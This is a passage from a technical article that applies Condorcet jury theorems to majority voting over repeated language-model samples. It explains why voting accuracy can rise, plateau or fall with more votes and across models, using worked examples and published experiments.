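The two columns add up to 100% in every row, and the votes don't show which column applies. Goodin likewise points out that if 60% of a large electorate supports one of two proposals, average competence must be either 0.60 or 0.40, and one still has to decide which.

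### More than two answers

Many questions people ask language models have more than two possible answers, and voting can get such a question right even when the model is right less than half the time. List and Goodin (2001), in *Epistemic Democracy*, extended the theorem to plurality voting over any number of options. Voters must still be independent, but competence now only requires each voter to be more likely to choose the correct option than any *particular* wrong one. The correct option is then more likely than any other to win, and its probability of winning approaches 1 as the number of voters grows.

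List and Goodin calculated how quickly this happens. They counted ties as failures, which lowers the figures for small groups.

| Correct option | Wrong options | 11 votes | 51 votes | 101 votes | 301 votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 49% | 52.7% | 55.7% | 58.0% | 63.6% |
| 50% | 30%, 20% | 66.4% | 93.7% | 98.7% | about 100% |
| 40% | 35%, 25% | 41.0% | 60.5% | 69.2% | 83.4% |
| 40% | 30%, 20%, 10% | 51.2% | 77.0% | 87.3% | 98.0% |
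| 30% | 20%, 20%, 20%, 10% | 36.0% | 65.3% | 81.2% | 98.0% |

Single voters in the first two rows are about equally accurate, but with 51 votes one group is right 56% of the time and the other 94%. In the last row each voter is wrong 70% of the time, yet by 51 votes the group is right more often than the group in the first row. Counting votes only as right or wrong would lead to the opposite prediction for the last row, because when *p* is 0.3, a strict majority of correct votes becomes less likely as votes are added.

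The *margin* is the probability of the correct answer minus that of the most common wrong answer. If the margin is positive, the correct answer is the mode, and the margin equals the gap *D* from the convergence bounds. If it is negative, the mode is a wrong answer.

Beating random guessing isn't enough to make the margin positive. With three options, guessing is right a third of the time, so a model that chooses the correct option 35% of the time and one wrong option 40% of the time does better than guessing, but voting will settle on that wrong option. List and Goodin note that better-than-chance voters are enough when errors are spread evenly across the wrong options. That condition is hard even to state for an open-ended mathematics question, which has no fixed list of options.

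A plurality vote also ignores how voters rank the options below their first choice. List and Goodin considered 51 voters who each have a 40% chance of choosing the correct option and a 30% chance of choosing each of two wrong ones. They put plurality's chance of getting the correct result at 66.6%. The Borda count, which awards points according to each voter's full ranking, reached 76.0% under their assumptions about how voters rank the remaining options. A sampled solution normally gives one answer without ranking the alternatives, so self-consistency can count only first choices.

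### How much the wrong answers matter

The earlier example from Gui and colleagues draws nine votes from 20 stored answers, eight of which are correct. It is small enough to work out by hand, with 167,960 possible draws.

If all 12 wrong answers agree, there are only two candidates, so the correct one needs at least five of the nine votes. That happens in 34,420 draws, or 20.5%. If all 12 wrong answers differ, two correct votes are enough, because no wrong answer can have more than one. At least two correct answers appear in 97.5% of draws. Another 2.4% contain exactly one, which produces a nine-way tie that the correct answer wins a ninth of the time. In total, the correct answer wins 97.8% of the time.

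Intermediate cases follow from the same kind of counting:

| How the 12 wrong answers divide | Vote correct |
|---|---|
| All the same | 20.5% |
| Two groups of six | 53.7% |
| Three groups of four | 70.3% |
| All different | 97.8% |

In the second row, the stored answers are split 40/30/30. Every row has a single-sample accuracy of 40% and the same number of correct stored answers.

Gui and colleagues prove that the first and last rows are the extremes. Let *R* be the number of correct answers among the *n* drawn. Whatever the arrangement of the wrong answers, the accuracy of the vote lies between

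$$P(R > n/2) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(R = n/2) \quad\text{and}\quad P(R \ge 2) + \tfrac{1}{n}P(R = 1).$$

The proof compares different groupings of the wrong answers on the same draw. Merging two groups never lowers the highest vote count among the wrong answers, so it never helps the correct answer. The correct answer's chance of winning therefore reaches its lower limit when all the wrong answers are the same and its upper limit when they all differ. If the question allows only a few wrong options, the best case for the correct answer is an even split among them. A four-option question has three wrong options, so its upper limit here is the 70.3% in the third row. With two options, all errors are the same, so the two limits are equal and the plurality vote reduces to Condorcet's majority vote.

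Evaluation results that record only whether each answer was right or wrong don't show exactly how accurate voting would be. Gui and colleagues tested this for nine-sample votes, using stored outputs on SuperGPQA, a large set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions. For four model configurations, the right-or-wrong record narrowed voting accuracy only to a range 16 to 33 points wide, about as large as the differences between the configurations. Adding the number of invalid outputs and the number of options reduced the width to between 8 and 14 points. Only a count of how often each answer appeared gave an exact figure.

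### Repeated samples are independent given the question

Human votes are rarely independent, even in a secret ballot, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to common causes. Jurors hear the same witnesses, reason with the same concepts and may sit in the same overheated room. If a witness misleads one juror, others have probably been misled too. Repeated samples have even more in common, since they come from the same model and prompt, so independence might seem like the first of Condorcet's conditions to give up.

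Condorcet's independence condition holds for repeated samples on a fixed question, because each sample is a fresh draw from the same answer distribution. The shared weights and training data affect the samples only through that distribution, so seeing one sample doesn't help someone who already knows the distribution predict the next.

The votes look strongly dependent only when many questions are pooled. If the first sample on a randomly chosen question is correct, the question is more likely to be easy, so the second sample is also more likely to be correct. In the Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct outputs that Bay and Yearick checked for independence, the correlation between the correctness of two samples was about 0.40 when pooled over all 500 problems. Within a problem it was close to zero, so nearly all of the pooled correlation comes from differences in difficulty.

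Jury theorists do the same by *conditioning* on the common causes, which means calculating probabilities with those causes held fixed. The version that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the Conditional Jury Theorem requires voters to be independent only with certain facts held fixed. But it needs a stronger competence premise, that each voter is right more than half the time for every possible value of those facts.

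The two premises are hard to justify together, as Franz Dietrich pointed out in 2008. Independence is plausible only if the facts held fixed include everything that influences several voters at once, such as the evidence shown to the jury. But those facts can be misleading. If a lying witness seems honest, for instance, a typical juror who hears that witness will probably be wrong.

For repeated sampling, we hold the question fixed. The samples are then independent because of how the program draws them, but competence would require the model to favour the correct answer on every question. When most samples make the same algebra mistake, they are like jurors misled by a convincing liar. Drawing more samples doesn't correct the mistake, just as adding jurors who hear the same testimony wouldn't correct the verdict.

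### Competence that varies between questions

Dietrich and Kai Spiekermann published a jury theorem in 2013 that allows for such cases. It keeps the premise of independence given the facts but weakens the competence premise. Competence may fall below one half, as long as each value above one half is at least as common as the value equally far below it. For example, a competence of 0.7 must be at least as common as 0.3.

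Under these premises the probability that the majority is correct still rises with each odd group size, but it no longer has to approach 1. If *p*(*x*) is the competence on a randomly drawn question *x*, then

$$\lim_{n\to\infty} P_n = P\big(p(x) > \tfrac12\big) + \tfrac12\,P\big(p(x) = \tfrac12\big).$$

In the limit, the probability that the vote is right goes to one on questions with competence above one half, goes to zero on questions below one half, and stays at one half on questions exactly at one half. Averaging these limits over the questions gives the formula, and this step doesn't use the weakened competence premise.

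That premise guarantees a steady rise. In the formula for the gain from two more votes, replacing *p* by 1 − *p* changes only the sign, so the gain on a question with competence 0.7 cancels the loss on a question with competence 0.3. If, for every *p* above 0.5, at least as many questions have competence *p* as have competence 1 − *p*, the net gain can't be negative.

Suppose a model has competence 0.8 on 60% of the questions in a two-option benchmark and 0.2 on the rest. A single sample is right 56% of the time. A vote of five samples scores 58.8%, a vote of 11 scores 59.8%, and more samples cannot raise accuracy above 60%. Someone who put the average of 0.56 into Condorcet's original theorem would wrongly expect accuracy to approach 100%, because they would be treating an average over questions as the model's competence on each one.

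The theorem assumes two options, so it needs one more change to fit self-consistency. The small Llama model was right more than half the time on only about 20% of Bay and Yearick's 500 mathematics problems, so even the weakened premise fails. The correct answer was still the most common one on about 45% of the problems, because the errors on many of them were scattered across different answers. With several possible answers, "competence above one half" has to become "a positive margin", meaning that the correct answer is more likely than any other single answer. Apart from ties for first place, majority-vote accuracy approaches the share of questions whose most common answer is correct, called the *modal-hit rate*, as the number of samples grows.

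This limit follows directly because each vote converges to its mode. The guarantee of a steady rise is harder to extend, because the argument for it depends on the symmetry between *p* and 1 − *p*, which exists only with two answers.

### Votes from different models

Sampling one model again can't change its most common answer, but adding other models can, since each has its own answer distribution and the rest might outvote a mistake typical of one model. This works only if the models make different mistakes.

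In the preprint *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on 305 four-option questions, at temperature zero and without internet access. When several models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 scored 84.3%, while the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 90.5%. Manrique and colleagues conclude that voting across models doesn't help and that better individual models or access to legal sources would help more.

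The comparison with the best model is a hard test, though. The vote scored almost ten points above the 15 models' average of 74.6% and beat 11 of them. Even without shared errors, a vote can do worse than its best member. Three independent voters who are right 90%, 60% and 60% of the time reach only 79.2% by majority vote. The vote would still have been a reasonable choice for someone who didn't know in advance which model was best on Colombian law.

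Unequal accuracy can't explain the whole shortfall. Fifteen independent voters with an average accuracy of 74.6% would reach about 98%. The real models fell far short because they tended to fail on the same questions and choose the same wrong option. Two models guessing among three wrong options would agree a third of the time, so chance alone probably doesn't explain 87% agreement.

Some of the shared failures had causes outside the models. Among the ten hardest questions, two were about a government resolution whose text the prompt didn't include, one depended on a 2024 court ruling that was probably too recent for the models' training data, and one had an answer option that contradicted itself. These are common causes in the jury theorem's sense, and adding a sixteenth model would not remove them.

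Manrique and colleagues also report that on 98.4% of the questions at least one model was right, and take this to mean that the group as a whole "knows" the answer. That figure is weaker evidence than it appears, because fifteen models guessing at random among four options would produce at least one correct answer 98.7% of the time.

The classical work on correlated voters helps to explain how shared errors limit a vote. Krishna Ladha's 1992 paper on the jury theorem described dependence by the correlation between pairs of voters. If every voter has competence *p* and the average correlation is ρ, the share of correct votes has variance

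$$\frac{p(1-p)}{n}\,\big[1 + (n-1)\rho\big].$$

If voters are independent, ρ is zero and the variance shrinks to zero as the group grows. If ρ is positive, the variance approaches ρ*p*(1 − *p*) instead, so the majority can be wrong even in a huge group.

How much correlation is too much? Cantelli's inequality, which limits how often a quantity falls far below its average, gives a simple answer for large groups with *p* above one half. The majority is sure to be more accurate than one voter if

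$$\rho < \left(\frac{p - 1/2}{p}\right)^2.$$

For *p* = 0.6 the threshold is 0.028, and for *p* = 0.8 it is 0.14. Boland, Proschan and Tong's 1989 model of an opinion leader shows that the threshold can't be raised in general. Each follower copies the leader with some probability and otherwise judges independently. Suppose everyone's competence is 0.6. If each follower copies the leader less than one time in six, the majority of a large group is right even when the leader is wrong. Above one in six, the majority is wrong whenever the leader is, so the group is only as accurate as the leader, at 60%. At one in six, the correlation between two followers is 1/36, or 0.028, which is the threshold for *p* = 0.6.

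Majority voting can still work when correlations are larger. Suppose two sets of two-option questions both have an average competence of 0.6 and a correlation of 1/12 between any two voters, who are independent once the question is fixed. In the first set, competence is 0.55 on eight ninths of the questions and 1 on the rest, so a large group gets every question right. In the second, competence is 0.7 on two thirds of the questions and 0.4 on the rest, so a large group gets only two thirds right. The results differ because pairwise correlation measures how much competence varies between questions, while the vote depends on how often competence drops below one half.

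In an early experiment with language models, *Examining Independence in Ensemble Sentiment Analysis*, Lefort, Benhamou and colleagues (2024) combined models including FinBERT and GPT-4 to judge the tone of financial text. Majority voting brought little improvement, and they concluded that the models were not independent. Their argument relies on the claim that a vote without independence shouldn't beat its best member, which the first of the two sets contradicts. Their conclusion may well be right, but the small improvement isn't enough to establish it, because unequal accuracy could also have produced that result.

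The same caution applies to estimates of a group's effective number of independent voters. This number is *n* divided by 1 + (*n* − 1)ρ, where ρ is the average correlation between voters' errors. Bay and Yearick cite a study of nine models acting as judges in which ρ was about 0.39, so the nine were equivalent to roughly two independent judges. That figure describes how precisely the nine verdicts measure the group's average accuracy, but it doesn't by itself determine how often their majority is right.

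Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, a preprint, derive the error that remains when the number of equally correlated models grows without limit. They give each model a hidden score on each true-or-false question. Part of the score is a random quantity *U* that all the models share, which can stand for how easy the question is, and the rest is the model's own noise. A model errs when its score falls below a cutoff. If each model has accuracy α, and ρ is now the correlation between hidden scores, the remaining error is

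$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\alpha)}{\sqrt{\rho}}\right),$$

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. For models that are right 80% of the time, this comes to 4.6% at ρ = 0.25 and 11.7% at ρ = 0.5.

The formula is a case of Dietrich and Spiekermann's limit. Once *U* is fixed for a question, the models err independently, and if *U* is low enough, their accuracy on that question falls below one half. The error floor is the probability of drawing such a question. Turkmen and colleagues prove that no way of combining the votes can get below this floor.

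Some models' errors are more correlated than others', so choosing which models to include can improve the vote. Turkmen and colleagues pick models one at a time, according to how much information each adds to those already chosen. On medical questions, general-knowledge questions and film reviews, this did better than picking the most accurate models, with the same number of model calls. In one medical example, a group of GPT models averaging 81% accuracy failed because nearly all of them made the same mistake. Four models from different companies, averaging 72%, got the answer right because only one of them was wrong and the others outvoted it.

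## Why average accuracy can rise and then fall as votes are added

Condorcet's formula implies that adding votes on a two-answer question steadily raises accuracy if single samples are right more than half the time, and steadily lowers it if they are right less than half the time. A benchmark usually contains both kinds of question, so its average accuracy can rise for the first few votes and then fall, even though accuracy on any single question never does both.

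### A worked example

Suppose a sample has a 0.85 chance of being correct on half the questions in a benchmark (the easy ones) and a 0.45 chance on the other half (the hard ones). Every question has two possible answers. The binomial formula then gives these accuracies, with normal approximations from 51 votes on:

| Votes | Easy questions | Hard questions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.0% | 45.0% | 65.0% |
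| 3 | 93.9% | 42.5% | 68.2% |
| 5 | 97.3% | 40.7% | 69.0% |
| 7 | 98.8% | 39.2% | 69.0% |
| 11 | 99.7% | 36.7% | 68.2% |
| 51 | 100% | about 24% | about 62% |
| 101 | 100% | about 16% | about 58% |
| Limit | 100% | 0% | 50% |

Average accuracy peaks at five votes, where it is a few hundredths of a point higher than at seven. From about 29 votes on, it is lower than for a single sample. Someone who tested only one, three and five votes would see accuracy rise each time and might reasonably decide to use a hundred.

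Average accuracy rises before it falls because two extra votes can change a result only when the lead is a single vote. On a question where each sample has a 0.85 chance of being correct, the correct answer soon leads by more than that, so further votes rarely change the result. When the chance is 0.45, the vote stays close for much longer, and extra votes keep turning right results into wrong ones.

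The formula for the effect of two more votes shows how different the speeds are. If *p* is the chance of a correct sample, going from *n* + 2 votes to *n* + 4 changes accuracy by

$$4p(1-p)\,\frac{n+2}{n+3}$$

times as much as going from *n* to *n* + 2 did. The factor 4*p*(1 − *p*) is 0.51 for the easy questions and 0.99 for the hard ones. Successive pairs of votes therefore add 8.9, 3.4, 1.5 and 0.6 points on the easy questions, while they take away 2.5, 1.8, 1.5 and 1.3 points on the hard ones. The third pair already costs slightly more than it gains. In total, the easy questions have only 15 points to gain and the hard ones have 45 to lose.

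### Conditions for a rise and a fall

Chen, Davis and colleagues (2024), in *Are More LM Calls All You Need?*, analysed this kind of mixture in general. In their model, a share *w* of the questions is easy, with a chance *p*₁ above one half of a correct sample. The rest are hard, with a chance *p*₂ below one half. Going from *n* votes to *n* + 2, for odd *n*, raises average accuracy if

$$w\,(2p_1-1)\,[p_1(1-p_1)]^{M} > (1-w)\,(1-2p_2)\,[p_2(1-p_2)]^{M}, \qquad M=\frac{n+1}{2}.$$

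The left side is proportional to the gain on easy questions and the right side to the loss on hard ones. Both sides shrink as *M* grows, but the side with the larger *p*(1 − *p*) shrinks more slowly. The question type whose chance of a correct sample is closer to one half therefore determines whether average accuracy rises or falls at large *M*, whatever the share of each type. Average accuracy eventually falls if *p*₁ + *p*₂ is above 1, because the chance for hard questions is then closer to one half, and eventually rises if the sum is below 1, because the chance for easy questions is closer.

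The shares determine how the curve begins. Setting *M* = 1 shows that the first two extra votes help if *w* is above

$$w_0 = \frac{(1-2p_2)\,p_2(1-p_2)}{(2p_1-1)\,p_1(1-p_1) + (1-2p_2)\,p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

There are then four possible shapes:

| | Easy share above *w*₀ | Easy share below *w*₀ |
|---|---|---|
| *p*₁ + *p*₂ above 1 | rises, then falls | only falls |
| *p*₁ + *p*₂ below 1 | only rises | falls, then rises |

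The theorem as printed in the 2024 preprint has some of these inequalities reversed. But the formula in its proof gives the table above, and the preprint's simulations agree with the table.

In the worked example, *p*₁ + *p*₂ is 1.3 and *w*₀ is about 0.22, so average accuracy rises and then falls on a benchmark with 50% easy questions. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are changed to 0.55 and 0.15, average accuracy instead starts at 35%, drops to 31.0% with five votes, and then climbs towards 50%. Someone who tested only a few votes on that benchmark would wrongly conclude that voting was harmful.

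Voting can still be more accurate than taking a single sample, even after accuracy falls from its peak. Suppose each sample had a 0.85 chance of being correct on 90% of the questions and a 0.45 chance on the other 10%. Average accuracy would rise from 81% with one vote to a peak of 93.4% with 13, then decline toward 90%. Votes beyond 13 would waste computation and lower accuracy by a few points.

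### Estimating the best number of votes

The peak comes where the gain and the loss balance. Setting the two sides of the inequality equal and solving gives Chen and colleagues' formula for the best number of votes:

$$n^* = \frac{2\,\ln\!\left(\dfrac{w}{1-w}\cdot\dfrac{2p_1-1}{1-2p_2}\right)}{\ln\!\left(\dfrac{p_2(1-p_2)}{p_1(1-p_1)}\right)}.$$

The formula applies only when the curve rises and then falls, and its result needs rounding to the nearest odd number. For the worked example, it gives 2 ln 7 / ln 1.94, or about 5.9, which rounds to five votes. A larger share of easy questions moves the peak to a higher number of votes.

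Chen and colleagues tested the formula on simulated benchmarks with 15 combinations of the three parameters. They estimated the parameters for each benchmark from 100 questions and reported that the predicted best number of votes matched the observed one every time. The best number ranged from 1 to 30. It was 30, for example, when 60% of questions were easy and the chances of a correct answer were 0.65 on easy questions and 0.40 on hard ones. Both chances were close to one half, so accuracy on each type changed slowly as votes were added. The simulated questions came in two types, so the match confirms the algebra but does not show how well two types describe an actual benchmark.

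For actual benchmarks, they fit a separate curve to each question. On a hard question, they approximate accuracy with *n* votes by

$$e^{-c_1 n - c_2\sqrt{n} + c_3},$$

and on an easy question by 1 minus such an expression. The constants *c*₁ and *c*₂ are positive and set how quickly accuracy approaches 0 or 1. Averaging the fitted curves over a set of questions with known answers predicts accuracy for any number of votes, and the user picks the number with the highest prediction. On simulated benchmarks, curves fitted to votes of one to five samples predicted accuracy up to 100 votes with a typical error between 0.1 and 1 percentage point.

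### The experiments with GPT-3.5

The tests on real questions used a January 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-3.5, so they are now of historical interest. Chen and colleagues used four multiple-choice datasets: 151 high-school physics questions from MMLU, 198 graduate-level science questions from GPQA, 817 questions about common falsehoods from TruthfulQA, and 500 claims from AVeriTeC. For each claim, the model had to decide whether the evidence supported it, refuted it, was conflicting or was insufficient.

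The researchers collected 400 answers to each question at a temperature of 0.1. To simulate a vote, they drew answers at random from those 400, with replacement, and averaged the results over 1,000 runs. They also tested a variant in which the model first reviews its answers and only the ones it accepts are counted, unless it rejects them all, in which case every answer is counted.

On AVeriTeC, accuracy rose and then fell for both methods as the number of votes went from 2 to 1,000. On the physics questions, accuracy followed the same pattern with plain voting, but it fell and then rose with voting after the review. The same questions can produce opposite curves because the review changes which answers enter the vote, and so changes which questions are hard.

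Chen and colleagues then classed questions with a positive margin as easy and the rest as hard. As votes were added, accuracy rose on the easy questions and fell on the hard ones. In one easy AVeriTeC example, the model gave the correct verdict 67% of the time. In one hard example, it gave the correct verdict 34% of the time and one particular wrong verdict 56%.

Two features of the design limit how far the results generalize. A vote of 1,000 drawn from 400 stored answers settles on the most common stored answer, which may differ from the answer the model would give most often when the top answers are nearly tied. And at a temperature of 0.1, the model repeats the same answer on most questions, so voting can do little to raise or lower accuracy. A higher temperature would change the answer distributions and could move or remove the peak in accuracy.

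### A smooth range of difficulty

Actual questions don't come in two levels of difficulty. Wang, Jain and colleagues (2024), in *Reasoning in Token Economies*, give each question its own chance *p* of a correct sample and assume that these chances follow a Beta distribution. This is a family of curves on the range from 0 to 1, with density proportional to

$$p^{a-1}(1-p)^{b-1}.$$

The average chance is *a*/(*a* + *b*), and the chances for individual questions cluster more tightly around it when *a* and *b* are larger. Average voting accuracy is the binomial formula averaged over this distribution.

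With *a* = 3 and *b* = 2, for example, a single sample is right 60.0% of the time. Accuracy rises to 62.9% with three votes, 64.3% with five and 66.2% with eleven. Its limit is 68.8%, the share of questions with *p* above one half. The rise is slow because many questions have *p* close to one half, and these need many votes before the majority settles.

This resembles the curves in the same paper's experiments, where self-consistency with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 improved smoothly as samples were added. Those experiments used 100 questions from each of five datasets. They were mainly meant to compare reasoning methods given the same amount of computation, and self-consistency usually did as well as more elaborate methods such as debates between copies of a model.

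A single Beta distribution can't produce a rise followed by a fall. The ratio of its density at *p* to its density at 1 − *p* is (*p*/(1 − *p*)) raised to the power *a* − *b*. If *a* is greater than *b*, this ratio is above 1 for every *p* above one half, which is Dietrich and Spiekermann's condition for a steady rise. If *a* is smaller than *b*, accuracy only falls, and if they are equal, it stays at 50%. A single Beta distribution fitted to a benchmark therefore can't predict a peak, whatever the data. The worked example doesn't meet Dietrich and Spiekermann's condition because half its questions have a chance of 0.45 and none have a chance of 0.55.

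Wang, Jain and colleagues also conclude that if voting steadily improves accuracy on a dataset, the distribution of *p* must peak above one half. That conclusion doesn't always hold when *p* doesn't follow a Beta distribution. If the model has a 0.05 chance of answering correctly on 60% of questions and a 0.75 chance on the other 40%, every extra pair of votes raises average accuracy, from 33% with one vote towards 40%. Voting can barely lower accuracy on the larger group, because the model already gets nearly all of those questions wrong with one vote.

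On a subset of problems whose correct answer was not the majority answer, they observed that accuracy fell as they added samples. This fall was expected because they selected the problems for having a wrong majority answer, and it doesn't show how common such problems are.

### Bounds from two samples per question

Estimating the whole distribution of difficulty takes many samples per question. In *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference*, a single-author preprint, Liu (2026) works out what two samples per question can establish. The method needs a set of questions with known answers and two independent samples for each. It assumes that each answer is either right or wrong and that the correct answer wins the vote only if it gets a majority.

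Let μ be the single-sample accuracy and ν the share of questions on which both samples are correct. On a question with chance *p*, both are correct with probability *p*², so ν estimates the average of *p*² over the questions. The accuracy of a three-sample vote is 3*p*² − 2*p*³ on each question. Its average depends on ν and on the average of *p*³, which two samples don't measure. But μ and ν limit how large or small that last average can be, and the three-vote accuracy *A*₃ must satisfy

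$$\nu + \frac{2(\mu-\nu)^2}{1-\mu} \;\le\; A_3 \;\le\; 3\nu - \frac{2\nu^2}{\mu}.$$

In the worked example, μ is 65% and ν is 46.25%, so three-vote accuracy must lie between 66.3% and 72.9%, and the true value is 68.2%. The range for three votes is never wider than 12.5 points. For more than three votes, Liu proves that question sets with at most three levels of difficulty always include the best and worst cases, which reduces the problem to one a computer can solve.

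The bounds become much less informative as the number of votes grows. These four question sets all have the same μ and ν as the worked example, so two samples per question could never tell them apart:

| Chance of a correct sample | One vote | Three votes | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 on half, 0.45 on half | 65.0% | 68.2% | 50% |
| 1 on 25%, 0.54 on 75% | 65.0% | 66.3% | 100% |
| 0.92 on 36%, just under 0.5 on 64% | 65.0% | 67.3% | 36% |
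| 0.71 on 91%, 0 on 9% | 65.0% | 72.9% | 91% |

The second set gains least from three votes but ends with perfect accuracy. By Liu's formulas, 36% and 100% are also the lowest and highest possible values of the limit. A small validation test can therefore support a decision about using three or five votes, but it may be almost no help in predicting accuracy with a thousand.

The same analysis gives two rules for three votes. First, three votes are certain to have higher average accuracy than one if pairs of samples with exactly one correct are more than twice as common as pairs with none correct. The rule applies in the worked example, where 37.5% of pairs have exactly one correct sample and 16.25% have none. Second, three votes can't raise or lower average accuracy by more than half the share of pairs with exactly one correct sample.

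Liu applied the method to yes-or-no tasks with three small open models. In one test, Llama 3.1-8B judged whether two Quora questions asked the same thing, at a temperature of 2. Of 6,144 pairs of samples, 2,310 had exactly one correct answer and 966 had none. After allowing for sampling error, the method guaranteed a gain of at least 0.70 points from three votes. When Liu drew a third sample for 1,024 of these cases, the observed gain was 3.22 points. In a similar test, Phi-4-mini judged whether a sentence answered a question. The guaranteed gain was 0.72 points, and the observed gain was 4.65.

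The same analysis can show that voting isn't worth the extra compute. When Qwen2.5-7B answered each question twice at a temperature of 0.2, it gave one right and one wrong answer on only 51 of 8,192 questions. After allowing for sampling error, this limited the possible accuracy gain from three or five votes to less than half a percentage point.

A large gain from voting can mean that the single samples were poor. On the Quora task, raising Llama's temperature from 0.2 to 2 increased the gain with five votes from about zero to 2.57 points. But it also lowered single-sample accuracy from about 65% to 60%, so five votes at the high temperature were still less accurate than one at the low temperature. In the Phi-4-mini test, three votes with randomly varied wordings of the question reached 81.15% accuracy, while one sample with a fixed, direct wording reached 84.28% on the same questions.

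### A judge of coding agents

A more recent example of a rise and fall comes from models that check other models' work. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark in which a judge model reads an output and decides whether it meets one specific requirement, called a rubric item. Human annotators supplied the correct verdicts. The benchmark includes 843 items about coding agents, whose records of messages, tool calls and results average 49,400 tokens.

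Peng and colleagues ran each of six judge models nine times at a temperature of 1 on a fixed fifth of the benchmark. On the coding items, five of the six scored higher with nine votes than with one, by 0.6 to 4.0 points. The exception was GPT-OSS-120B, an open model that OpenAI released in 2025. Compared with one vote, its score was 0.6 points higher with three votes, 0.1 lower with five, 1.3 lower with seven and 3.6 lower with nine.

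To explain this, they divided the items by whether GPT-OSS-120B had been right in more than half of its nine runs. It had been on 80.2% of them, and there accuracy rose with votes, to 99.6% with seven. On the other 19.8%, accuracy fell:

| Votes | Accuracy on the 19.8% of items usually judged wrongly |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10.5% |
| 3 | 6.5% |
| 5 | 4.4% |
| 7 | 2.4% |
| 9 | 0.0% |

The zero at nine votes follows from the method. If a judge is right in fewer than five of its nine runs on an item, a vote of all nine must be wrong. Fresh samples could show that the judge is usually right on some of these items and had an unlucky set of runs. The steady decline before that point matches the theory for items the judge gets right less than half the time, but the zero doesn't show that the judge can't get a fifth of the items right.

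The division also can't account for the whole drop in the score. A group that makes up 19.8% of the items and starts at 10.5% accuracy contributes only about 2.1 points to overall accuracy, so overall accuracy can't have fallen by more than that. The reported score is *balanced accuracy*, which gives equal total weight to the items the agent satisfied and those it didn't. Only about 17% of the coding items were unsatisfied. If the tested fifth had the same proportion, it contained about 29 unsatisfied items, spread over four categories that also count equally. Changing the verdict on one of them could move the score by nearly two points, so a few changed verdicts could produce the fall.

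Peng and colleagues recommend starting with three to five votes and checking whether more are worth their cost. Most of the gain for the other judges came within that range, and more votes could not correct errors that a judge made consistently.

### More than two possible answers

The two-answer formulas suit the yes-or-no verdicts in these tests but not open-ended questions, where the correct answer can be the most common one even if its chance is below one half. Chen and colleagues allow for this by using the margin in their general definition of an easy question, but their theorem and the formula for the best number of votes assume two answers.

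Accuracy can also rise and then fall on a single question if it has many possible answers. Suppose a model gives the correct answer 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 35% of the time, while the remaining 35% of samples all give different wrong answers. With ties broken at random, accuracy is 30.0% with one vote, 32.6% with three and 39.8% with five. The scattered answers rarely get a second vote, so one of the two common answers soon wins most of the time, and the correct one has a fair chance while the sample is small. With more votes, the small lead of the common wrong answer starts to matter. Accuracy drops to about 27% with 101 votes and approaches zero as more are added. A peak in a benchmark's average accuracy therefore doesn't prove that the benchmark mixes easy and hard questions, unless the questions have only two answers.

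*Reasoning in Token Economies* extends the Beta model to several answers with a Dirichlet distribution, which assigns random probabilities to all the options at once. In simulations with three options, voting again improved accuracy when the distribution favoured the correct option. The paper's formula counts only strict-majority wins, so it understates the accuracy of a plurality vote.

Liu's lower bound on accuracy still holds for plurality voting, because a strict majority is also a plurality, but the upper bound doesn't. In a test on 496 GSM8K problems, Qwen3-14B was correct in 91.89% of single samples. With nine samples, the correct answer had a strict majority on 92.74% of the problems and won a plurality vote on 93.25%. The difference between majority and plurality was small because the model was so often right. It could be much larger on harder problems where the wrong answers vary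 more.

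## Where accuracy levels off in large sets of stored samples

As the number of samples in a vote grows, voting accuracy should approach the modal-hit rate, while coverage, the share of questions with at least one correct sample, can keep rising. Checking this requires votes of many sizes on many questions, and drawing fresh samples for every vote would take too much computation. Researchers instead draw one large pool of samples per question, store it, and use it to calculate how accurate any smaller vote would be.

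### Calculating the curves from one pool

Suppose the pool for one question contains six samples, of which three give the correct answer A, two give B and one gives C. There are 20 ways to choose three samples from it. In ten of them, A has at least two votes and wins. In another six, each answer gets one vote, so A wins a random tie-break a third of the time. In the other four, A loses. A three-sample vote is therefore correct (10 + 2)/20 = 60% of the time, compared with 50% for a single sample. Coverage is 95%, because only one of the 20 choices leaves out A. Averaging these figures over all questions gives one point on the voting curve and one on the coverage curve.

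Coverage has a simple formula. If *c* of the *N* stored samples are correct, the chance that *n* of them include a correct one is

$$1 - \binom{N-c}{n}\bigg/\binom{N}{n},$$

where the fraction is the share of *n*-sample subsets that contain only wrong answers. Voting accuracy is harder to calculate, since a large pool has far too many subsets to list. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, averaged the results of 100 random subsets of each size. Gui and colleagues found a way to get the exact average. For each possible number of correct votes, their program counts the ways to fill the remaining places so that no wrong answer gets more. It needs only the number of samples that gave each answer.

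Reusing one pool makes different numbers of votes easier to compare, because the same lucky or unlucky samples affect all of them. It also lets researchers try a new voting rule without running the model again. But the results become less informative as the number of votes approaches the size of the pool. In the example, a vote of all six samples always returns A, although six fresh samples could easily favour B. Any two subsets of 9,000 samples from a pool of 10,000 share at least 8,000 samples, so their votes will nearly always agree, but this doesn't show that a new pool would give the same result.

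The calculation also depends on recognising equivalent answers. On one algebra question in Gui and colleagues' data, four correct outputs gave 11/2 and nine gave 5.5, and the parser counted these as different answers. It split correct outputs this way on 123 of 500 problems for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. But using the answer key to merge the correct forms would have raised the accuracy of nine-sample votes by only 0.84 points, far less than the loss from the cruder parser described earlier.

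Discarding invalid outputs can make voting look much more effective than it is. The largest effect mentioned earlier, 49.11 points, came from Vicuna-13B, an older open model, on Snarks, a task with two options. The model answered correctly in 28.18% of its outputs, and a nine-sample vote that ignored invalid outputs scored 68.29%. Much of this apparent 40-point gain came from discarding outputs that didn't answer the question.

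### Ten thousand samples per problem

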